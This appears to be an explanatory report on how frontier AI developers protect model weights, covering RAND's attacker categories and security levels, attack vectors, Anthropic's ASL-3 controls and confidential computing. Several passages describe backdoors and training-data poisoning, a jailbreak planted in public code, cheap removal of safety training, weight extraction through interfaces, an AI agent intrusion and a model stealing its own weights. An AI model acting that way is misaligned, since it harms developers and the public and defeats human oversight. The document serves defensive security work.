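# Security guidelines for developers of highly capable AI models

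## What do security guidelines for AI developers protect, and why?

Security guidelines for AI developers describe how frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, should protect those models from theft and tampering. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like any large firm, they have to protect email, source code, customer records and payroll. Unlike most firms, they also have to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and enough chips can run the model and change it.

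Research organisations, industry groups and governments have written security guidelines for AI developers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), sets out a five-level scale of protection as a voluntary benchmark for companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational practices draws on publications by the AI developers that belong to the forum and on recommendations from their security staff. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. The government wrote a separate code for AI because it differs from ordinary software, for example in its exposure to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.

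### Weights, and where they are readable

A large language model is a fairly short program that performs an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Developers start with random weights and feed the program text. The program predicts the next fragment of each passage, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. In shorter rounds of training afterward, the developer rewards the model for following instructions, finishing tasks and refusing dangerous requests.

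The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but a model can fit on a pocket-sized drive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in about four and a half hours.

Encryption protects a model's weights only some of the time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends strong encryption for weights in storage, including backups, and for weights sent over a network. But a chip usually needs the actual numbers to compute with them, so the weights must be decrypted first. During training, they stay in readable form in the chips' memory for the whole run. The training system also periodically saves a snapshot, or checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy the work, and each checkpoint is a usable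 earlier version of the model. Researchers later load the weights again to fine-tune the model, test it or study its inner workings. Running the finished model for customers puts readable copies in the memory of many more machines, often in a cloud company's data centres, for as long as customers send requests. The number of these machines grows as demand for the model increases.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using hardware that keeps data protected from the host machine and its administrators even while the chip is processing it. In 2024, RAND listed it among the measures that developers should adopt first, along with keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, and noted that none of the listed measures was yet widely used.

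### Why adaptability raises the stakes

The models are both highly capable and highly adaptable. Capability here is relative. RAND counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. A model is adaptable in that the same weights can perform many tasks, and can be adapted to new ones with a little further training or with software built around the model.

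A stolen AI model can give a thief more than an ordinary program would, because the thief can also adapt it to do other things, sometimes for very little money. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), researchers removed the safety training of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, with about $200 of rented computing. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* = 8, the attacker trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the almost 17 million in the original table.

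Llama 2 is an old and fairly small model, so the $200 is no guide to today's price. But Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. The best counter-evidence they cite is that removing harmful material from the training data can resist this kind of retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. A developer that wants to sell a model with expert knowledge of biology or computer intrusion can't rely much on this approach.

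Besides fine-tuning the model, a thief could connect it to a web browser, a command line or laboratory software and run many copies of it as agents, with no one reading the logs. The developer could not recall the stolen weights, just as it could not recall weights it had chosen to publish.

Stolen weights are useless without chips and people who know how to run them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) says that in some cases, but not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. A foreign intelligence service or a rival company with its own data centre would gain most of what a research programme produced, but a lone criminal with two terabytes of weights and a gaming computer would gain very little.

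### The other assets, and three ways to fail

Weights come first on the list of assets, but developers also need to protect algorithmic insights, training data, and the systems that train and serve models. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better, and they are found in code, documents and people's heads. Unlike stolen weights, which give a rival today's model, stolen insights help it build the next one. Training data costs a great deal to collect and clean, and some of it may be confidential. The training and serving systems need protection because attackers can use them to reach the other assets, and because computing power is worth money. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals with no interest in copying the weights steal login tokens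 and resell access to models at the victim's expense. Investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day.

Security specialists classify failures by which of three aims they compromise. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intended, and availability means that they work when people need them.

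In July 2026, an intruder accessed internal datasets and several credentials at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company identified the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. The breach seems to have compromised confidentiality but not integrity, since Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with the platform's public models.

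At the coding company Cursor, a leaked access key led to an attacker distributing tampered software. Cursor had given the key to Fireworks AI, a firm that runs models for other companies, and the key leaked in October 2026. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions, found passwords and tokens in some of them, and used those to get into Cursor's internal tools. On October 29, the attacker put a tampered copy of a popular coding extension into Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, reached at most 5,000 users and tried to open a hidden remote login on their machines.

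For AI, protecting integrity also means preventing attackers from tampering with the model's behaviour. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A basic form of subversion is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger phrase and then, for example, writes insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about secret loyalties, where a model would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. They judged that models at the time were not capable of this, but later models may be.

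Backdoors are already practical. Banerjee and Aarne recount how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get past the model's guardrails without anyone having to break into DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Those models are small by frontier standards, so the result doesn't show how many documents a frontier model would need. But it suggests that attackers may not need proportionally more documents as training sets grow, while defenders have more text to search.

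Tampering of this kind is hard to find afterwards because it slightly changes a great many of the model's weights rather than adding a suspicious line of code. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered the weights since the developer signed them, but it can't show whether the training data was tampered with. In guidelines reproduced in ASIS's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*, US and UK agencies ask developers to be able to restore a "known good state" after a compromise. If the training data was poisoned, the last good state may be a checkpoint from months earlier, and the developer may not be able to identify it.

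Availability gets less attention in the guidelines. Banerjee and Aarne think the market mostly takes care of it, because an outage immediately reduces revenue. Their example of a failure is an attacker flooding a data centre with traffic. Defenders can also reduce availability themselves. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reported that Fireworks switched off its batch service and its customers' self-service transfers of training datasets after the October attacks. The aims can also conflict. The Frontier Model Forum recommends robust backups of model files, but every backup is another copy that could be stolen, which is in tension with RAND's advice to keep few copies.

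### Information security, operational security and misuse

Information security protects systems and data by controlling who can log in, which machines can reach which others and what is encrypted. Operational security, a term of US military origin, covers people's habits, the premises they work in and what they disclose. An engineer who describes an unpublished training method to a friend at a rival company has breached operational security, and so has a team that leaves the method on a whiteboard during a visitor's tour, even though no computer failed. Operational security matters most for algorithmic insights, because an idea that makes training much cheaper may be short enough to pass on in a sentence, whereas no one can memorise a trillion weights.

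Attacks tend to involve both. Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined case set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives use deceptive emails to steal logins from a developer's engineers. The operatives use the logins to study how the company filters its training data. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filter, and the company's next coding model comes out with a backdoor.

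Safeguards against misuse by ordinary customers are a separate matter. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. The terminology is not settled, and the Frontier Model Forum lists misuse alongside theft among the things that security should prevent. Filters and account checks run on the developer's own servers, so a thief who steals the weights can run the model without them, but someone who only gains unauthorised use of the model is still subject to them. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* relays a report that an outside group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to security researchers and legitimate IT organisations. Such access is serious, but a developer that discovers it can shut it off.

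### Controls, baselines and overlays

These guidelines use terms that the security profession settled long before AI. A control is a single safeguard that someone can specify and check. For example, "Nobody can copy the weights out of storage without a second person's approval" is a control because an auditor can test it, while "Take good care of the weights" is too vague to test. Large catalogues list hundreds of controls. The best known is SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

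No organisation needs every control in a catalogue, so the publishers also offer baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems of a given sensitivity. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use. Many catalogue entries leave blanks, such as which actions need two approvals. An overlay for AI developers could fill that blank with "any export of model weights" and explain how to apply the rule on a training cluster. It could also add controls that the catalogue lacks.

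### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, for instance through Microsoft's email systems. The Fireworks breaches of October 2026 come closest to a confirmed theft. Attackers first used the company's internal credentials to reach secrets in customers' accounts. Later that month they got in again through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. In an updated notice on November 9, the company acknowledged that the breaches had also affected "incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, which 杨 describes as unfinished model weights.

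Outsiders have therefore reached model weights, but the unfinished models belonged to customers of Fireworks, a hosting company. No theft of a frontier developer's own weights appears to have become known by early December 2026.

The lack of publicly known thefts of leading models is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that had obtained such a model would have good reason to keep it secret. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, describes security assessments that found OpenAI and Anthropic still vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Early assurances from a company that has just suffered a breach also deserve some caution. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* notes that Fireworks said at first that it had found no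 evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models.

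## Which attackers should a developer be able to stop?

The people who might want to steal a model range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, and the cost of keeping them out rises steeply with their capability. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and proposes five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Without such a scale, outsiders could not tell whether a developer promising strong security meant security against a lone hacker or against a foreign intelligence service. Others have since adopted these terms. For example, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's SL5 label for its own standard.

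### Five kinds of attacker

Nevo and colleagues describe each category of operation using an imaginary team with a certain amount of skill, time and money. An operation belongs to the lowest category whose team could roughly match it.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Expertise and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Limited professional skill, no tools or servers prepared in advance |
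| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broad security skills, personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals with major infrastructure, or an insider with much less skill and money but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Hackers, spies and break-in specialists, with legal cover and the power to intercept communications |
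| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge, infrastructure and access built over decades |

The budget covers only the operation, not the tools and access the attacker already had. This makes a big difference for states. Even if a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, an agency that already has one can use it again at little extra cost, so an attack that uses it can cost less than $500,000.

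The categories apply to operations rather than organisations. A capable criminal group is running an OC2 operation when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies, and an OC3 operation when it picks out one developer and works on it for months. States also vary their effort. The most capable ones can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run OC5 operations against only a handful of targets. For scale, US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports cited by Nevo and colleagues. A developer worried about a particular state therefore has to consider how much that state wants the model.

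OC3 is an unusual category because it includes both ten professional criminals working together and insiders such as a senior researcher with a grudge. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only partly. Firewalls, for example, do little against an insider who already has authorized access.

### Thirty-eight ways in

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 of them in nine categories. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if several experts vouched for non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

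Four of the categories cover ordinary computer intrusion:

- **Running unauthorised code.** An attacker uses a flaw in a program that its owner has not updated. The breach at the password manager LastPass began this way, through media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.
- **Compromising existing credentials.** An employee types a password into a fake login page.
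- **Undermining the access control system.** An attacker finds a mistake in the software that checks logins.
- **Bypassing the main defences.** Someone has left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

One category of attack is specific to AI. It includes distillation, in which someone collects many of a model's answers and uses them to train an imitation.

The remaining four go beyond software:

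- **Nontrivial access to data or networks.** Spies tap a communications line, or pick up the faint signals that computers give off.
- **Physical access.** An intruder gets into an office, a data centre or an employee's home. At the far end, this category includes an armed break-in and a military takeover.
- **Supply chain attacks.** Someone tampers with equipment or software before the developer installs it.
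- **Human intelligence.** A foreign service bribes an employee, or has one of its agents apply for a job.

The list covers only theft of weights. An attacker can poison training data to give a model a backdoor without using any of these 38 methods, so a developer could defend well against all of them and still release a backdoored model. The list also omits the possibility that the model itself steals its weights. In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat their own AI systems as a new type of insider threat.

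### How likely is each attack to work?

Nevo and colleagues asked experts to judge how feasible each attack vector was for each category of attacker. They interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats. The experts first gave estimates on a scale from 1 to 5, where each step covers 20 percentage points. Nevo and colleagues then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where experts debated the scores.

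A few rows from the result, with the scores turned back into percentages:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a flaw in the machine-learning software | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
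| Bribing an insider | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

Each percentage is the chance that one operation succeeds at one step that helps it reach the weights, not the chance of losing the weights. A state that gets an agent hired, for example, still has to get that agent near the weights and then get the data out.

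The estimates also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protection, so a well-defended developer should do better than most rows of the table indicate. The exceptions are attack vectors that consist of beating a particular defence, because the experts assumed that the defence was in place. The row on isolated networks therefore gives little reason to expect that disconnecting a network will stop a determined state.

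The scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to carry out the attack. A military takeover presumably scores low partly because few governments would risk one, but more might in a crisis.

Even a low score can leave a developer at risk, because many people may try the attack. If ten amateurs try it independently and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts on one company are not fully independent, since a good defence may stop them all, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 10%.

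### How far can anyone trust the estimates?

The numbers are rough. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of scores, and most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors. Nevo and colleagues used what they call a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an arithmetic average, and they overruled experts whose claims contradicted known cases. They also showed people draft scores, which may have biased the responses toward those scores. Their counts are inconsistent too. Nine vectors in their table score in the lowest band for OC1 to OC3 but higher for states, but the text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.

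The experts agreed fairly well about digital intrusion and the weaker attackers. They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and about what OC4 and OC5 can do. Most agreed that there is large uncertainty about the AI-specific attacks. So the estimates are weakest for foreign states, the attackers for which a developer would most like to have good estimates.

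If the estimates for states are wrong, they are probably too low. National security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about never became public, so anyone who counts only detected attacks will underestimate the best attackers. States have also used new methods for years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and no list of attack methods can include the ones that are still undiscovered. Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign government working in secret. A developer whose own government might try to take the weights has a considerably harder problem.

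The scores date from 2024, and seven of the vectors, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, were marked as likely to change very quickly. AI has since got much better at finding software flaws. In May 2025, Thiergart pointed to a case from the week before, in which someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. The autonomous agent system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further. The category definitions still work, because they compare an operation with what a human team could do. But a person with $1,000 and a good model may now belong in a higher category than OC1. A developer that chose its defences in 2024 based on who its attackers were, rather than what they could do, should probably move some of those attackers up a category or two.

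There is also almost no record to check the scores against. The closest evidence Nevo and colleagues cite is news coverage of two leaked models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in 2024, which is too little to validate 190 estimates. The table is still a reasonable guide to which attacks only states can manage and which ones almost anyone can, and Nevo and colleagues mostly use it for that comparison.

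### Five levels of protection

Nevo and colleagues used the scores to assign defences to security levels. If an attack scores above 1 for a category of attacker, the defences against it belong in the lowest level that has to stop that category. On their scores, 10 of the 38 vectors are within reach of OC1, 15 of OC2, 29 of OC3, 37 of OC4 and all 38 of OC5. The biggest increase is therefore from SL2 to SL3, which adds 14 vectors. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, since some measures support others and some don't guard against a particular attack.

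In 2024, RAND attached timescales to measures rather than to whole levels, so the last column of this table is uneven.

| Level | Should stop | Main measures it adds | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Login with a second factor, access logs, regular updates, standard security products | Readily, with existing products and stricter settings |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews | Mostly current best practice, applied everywhere |
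| SL3 | OC3 | Few people with access, software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence | In 2024: most of the urgent measures within about a year. In 2026: the whole level in six to 12 months |
| SL4 | OC4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, a security team with experience of state attackers, four independent layers | Confidential computing feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024 |
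| SL5 | OC5 | Fully isolated networks, extremely reliable suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers | Not possible in 2024; key measures might take around five years |

The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2, just as an OC3 attacker can do whatever an OC2 attacker can. A company with an isolated network but weak password rules has not reached SL5 or even SL2. Nevo and colleagues generally advise developers to finish one level before spending heavily on the next. However, they advise developers that need to move up several levels within a few years to start early on whatever takes longest, such as rebuilding a data centre.

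The number of layers doubles from two to four to eight to account for how many unknown flaws the attacker may have. Suppose an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers failed independently. Two layers would then let through 9% of attempts, four about 0.8% and eight less than 0.01%. Independence is hard to achieve, however. If one administrator's account controls all eight layers, the protection against an attacker who takes over that account is much closer to that of a single layer.

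Each level is defined by an outcome. A system has reached SL3, for example, if it can probably stop an OC3 attacker. The measures in the table come from what Nevo and colleagues call a benchmark, a list of what the experts thought a system at each level would need at a minimum. A company might reach a level by somewhat different means, or adopt every measure and still fall short because it carried some of them out badly. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop their attackers, or most of them, but the standard for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

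The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were more fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence doesn't settle the question. The most controversial measures at these levels were those that would slow down research or make it harder for staff to work together. A company may also be unable to reach SL5 alone. Nevo and colleagues expected it to require help from the national security community, and Thiergart said that, unlike the lower levels, it would require coordination across industry and government.

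Nevo and colleagues deliberately don't say which level a developer needs. They say it depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get similar abilities elsewhere. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise describe what a company would probably need to do if it wanted to protect a certain asset from a certain attacker. They apply the five categories of attacker to research secrets and note that a company might choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the secrets.

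However, the framework suggests that developers should not stop at SL2. SL2 does not account for insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues call one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Deceived employees and stolen logins add to the problem, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account has much the same access as the employee.

### From a goal to a specification

A company that aims to "stop organised criminals and insiders" still has to work out which defences to build. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 helps only partly. Some entries are specific, such as limiting how many requests a single login can make. Others, such as "security-minded hardware sourcing" or a security team with more capacity than at SL2, are so vague that two companies could do very different things and both meet them.

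In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* replaced this outline with a specification of 262 controls, adapted from the NIST catalogue SP 800-53. The controls are still meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, close to the 29 that were within reach of OC3 on the 2024 scores. RAND designed the controls so that a developer can introduce them in stages and finish within six to 12 months.

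A specification makes it possible to compare companies. Two developers that both claim SL3 under the 2024 definition may have different opinions about what criminals can do. With a shared list, an auditor can check both companies against each control and report which controls are missing. The developer's own staff can estimate the cost of each gap and decide who will close it. A customer or a government can name the list in a contract or a rule, which is hard to do with a phrase like "can likely thwart". The controls come from a catalogue that many security teams and auditors already know, so they don't have to learn a new system.

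Six to 12 months is RAND's design goal and may not be a good forecast for every company. A developer that already keeps its weights in a few places and logs all access to them has much less to do than one whose researchers keep copies on their own machines. The estimate fits with RAND's earlier view that companies could carry out most of the urgent measures within about a year if they prioritized them. If it is roughly right, lack of time is not a good excuse for a frontier developer to remain below SL3 for long.

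### Does a completed checklist stop an attacker?

A critic could object that a company can have all 262 controls on paper and still have its weights stolen, because attackers look for a control that someone set up wrongly or a route that nobody thought of. Nevo and colleagues also stress that different kinds of attack are often separate paths to the weights, so extra spending on defending against one does not make up for a gap in another. A company with 261 of the controls in place could still lose its weights if the missing one would have found a forgotten copy on an old server.

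Some evidence for this worry comes from outside AI. US intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. Nevo and colleagues conclude that the requirements and resources in those sectors are not enough to consistently keep foreign states out.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) offered its benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions, not to replace them or to prove that a company is secure. It described the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the caveat for research secrets in July 2026. On this view, the benchmarks are mainly useful for identifying companies that are likely to be vulnerable. Experts would expect a company that falls well short of the SL3 list, without having done something equivalent, to be vulnerable to OC3 attackers.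 Meeting the whole list removes the known reasons to expect that, but unknown ones may remain.

This answer is fair for the 2024 benchmarks but harder to give for the new specification. RAND describes the 262 controls as a "standardized framework", whereas its researchers wrote in 2024 that the levels were not meant for use as a standard. On December 4, 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which relays a Financial Times report, called RAND's levels "a widely accepted set of standards" and put both companies at or just below SL3. Once the press, investors and governments compare companies by level, a company has a reason to pursue the rating for its own sake. Nevo and colleagues partly anticipated this when they warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs.

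The best remedy is to test whether attacks succeed as well as whether the controls are in place. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 already includes a well-funded red team, an outside group of elite specialists who attack the company's systems with access to its designs and code, and who also act as a malicious insider. At SL4, the company's testers have to try to get the weights out, both by hand and with automated tools. A failed attack by a skilled team is better evidence of security than a completed checklist, though it shows only that this team did not succeed in the time it had. Realistic tests are also much easier to arrange at SL3 than at higher levels. A company can hire ten experienced professionals for several months, which is roughly an OC3 operation. A realistic test of SL5 would require a thousand people working for several years with a state's tools and legal powers, so nobody outside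 a major government can run one.

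## How are model weights and access to them protected?

Developers need different safeguards for model weights on the training cluster, in storage, during research and on the servers that handle customer requests, because no single safeguard protects the weights at every stage.

### From the training cluster into storage

A cluster that saves a checkpoint every hour for three months produces more than 2,000 of them. The simplest safeguard is to delete the ones nobody needs and keep the rest in one closely monitored place. People tend to undo this over time, because researchers who want to compare checkpoints find it quicker to copy them somewhere convenient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes cloud policies that block anyone from writing model weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. The block works even when an employee forgets the rule, but it only covers storage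 that those policies govern.

The Frontier Model Forum's recommended encryption includes AES-256, a standard cipher, for stored weights and TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages, for weights in transit. An AES-256 key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so an attacker trying to guess it would face 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities. In effect, encryption lets a developer protect a terabyte of weights by guarding a 32-byte key, which is small enough to keep inside a dedicated hardware device that can use the key without revealing it. However, a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key to read the weights. The Forum also recommends separation of duties, which in this case would mean that the people who run the storage system do not control the keys.

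Encryption does nothing against someone whom the system allows to decrypt the file, or against an intruder who has taken over that person's account.

### Two people for one copy

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access their work requires. At an AI company, this means most staff get no access to the model weights. Someone who builds a product on a model, or tests how it answers medical questions, only needs to send it text and read the replies.

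Some people still need broader access, and two-party authorisation limits what any one of them can do alone. In the simplest version, an engineer requests access, a colleague approves the request, and the access software grants permission for a limited time. The administrator of that software remains a weak point because they may be able to switch the rule off.

Thiergart and colleagues allow for a stronger form that uses cryptography so that no single person holds the whole key. If the key is a string of bits *k*, a device generates a random string *r* of the same length, gives *r* to one custodian and gives *k* ⊕ *r* to the other, where ⊕ means adding the strings bit by bit and dropping the carries. Each share alone reveals nothing about *k*, but adding the two shares gives *k* back. An administrator who disables the approval software therefore still cannot decrypt the file.

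Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights. This prevents an attacker from gaining access with a single stolen account, but once the request is approved, the first employee might use the access in ways the second never considered. Requiring approval for each export, rather than access as a whole, would give tighter control but be slower.

Approvers also get careless, as Anthropic found with employees who review commands proposed by an AI coding agent. Their review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost every command they see is harmless. Carelessness should be less of a problem in two-party authorisation for weights if requests are rare, which is another reason to limit how many people need the file. The NIST text for this control, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests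 rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

### Research without a copy of the file

Researchers are the hardest group to restrict because some of them need to work directly with the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and research into a model's inner workings involves reading the values that pass between its layers.

A developer can let researchers do much of their work on a model through an interface. The researcher submits a training job or a question about the model, a protected system runs it, and only the result comes back. The interface has to limit what it returns, because detailed outputs can reveal the weights. For example, a layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. Suppose a researcher could choose any *x* and read *y* exactly. Setting one entry of *x* to 1 and the rest to 0 would return one column of *W*, and repeating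 this for each entry would return the whole table. Even public interfaces have leaked a little in this way. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further, since it is designed to stop the strongest states. It requires every system that directly reads the weights to be inside a "weight enclave", a small isolated network within a single building. Researchers cannot open an interactive coding session there. They write a program outside, and it runs in the enclave only after it has passed tests and received a cryptographic signature. This rule would probably slow research on a model's inner workings more than any other kind of work, because that research often consists of small experiments, each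 based on the result of the last. To reduce the delay, the standard lets unreviewed experimental code run in confined environments outside the enclaves, where it cannot access the weights directly.

The signature rule is a strict form of a broader approach that lets a machine run only approved software. This approach blocks every program that is not on a list, whereas antivirus software usually blocks only programs known to be bad. Anthropic applies a version of it to employees' devices. The approach stops most malware regardless of how it arrived, but it is less effective against an attacker who misuses a program on the list, such as a tool that runs scripts.

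### What happens to a stolen login under ASL-3

Anthropic has applied its stricter tier of safeguards, ASL-3, to its more capable models since 2025. The tier's security controls are meant to prevent theft of model weights, though the tier also covers misuse by customers. In February 2026 the company listed ten notable controls, most of which can be read as obstacles to an attacker who has tricked an engineer into giving up a password.

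A stolen password is not enough to log in, because the engineer also uses a hardware key that responds only to the genuine site. A fake login page therefore can't capture anything usable from the key. If the attacker steals an active session instead, the system rejects it unless it comes from a device that Anthropic manages. Operations on the most sensitive resources must also come from an approved network location, which should make a stolen token useless on the attacker's own machines. Privileged cloud sessions expire after an hour. An attacker who gets past these controls by taking over the engineer's laptop still faces the ban on unapproved software, the requirement for a second employee's approval, and the barriers between more and less sensitive parts of the network.

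Anthropic collects logs from across its systems in one place, where software looks for unusual patterns. One such pattern would be an account reading an entire weight file after previously reading only small parts of one. Alerts from this software help only if the intruder cannot delete the logs and someone responds before the copied weights leave the network. Limits on outgoing data, also among the ten controls, give responders more time.

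Anthropic states that ASL-3 is not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws, or "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the staff best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the shared number 3 does not mean that the two standards offer the same protection.

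The list describes types of control but gives few details of how well they work. For example, Anthropic does not publish the permitted rate of outgoing data. Withholding the rate is reasonable because it could help an attacker, but outsiders cannot tell from the list how long stealing a model would take.

### Confidential computing, step by step

All the safeguards described so far control who can reach a machine that holds readable weights. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from the machine itself and its administrators. This protection matters most when a developer runs its model in another company's data centre.

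A developer that used the full method on AI chips would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Root of trust.** The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip during production, in a form that software cannot read. It also certifies the matching public key, so that anyone can check a signature made by that chip.
2. **Measured start-up.** When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software, the firmware, carries the manufacturer's signature. It computes a fingerprint of what it loads, which changes completely if even one bit of the software changes.
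3. **Attestation.** The developer's key server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprints and returns them. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old, valid answer.
4. **Release of the key.** The server compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
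5. **Decryption inside the chip.** The chip closes its memory to the host computer and only then decrypts the weights. The host has handled nothing but encrypted data.
6. **Encrypted output.** The chip encrypts its results before it lets the host have them. Large models run on many chips at once, so the links between chips need encryption as well.

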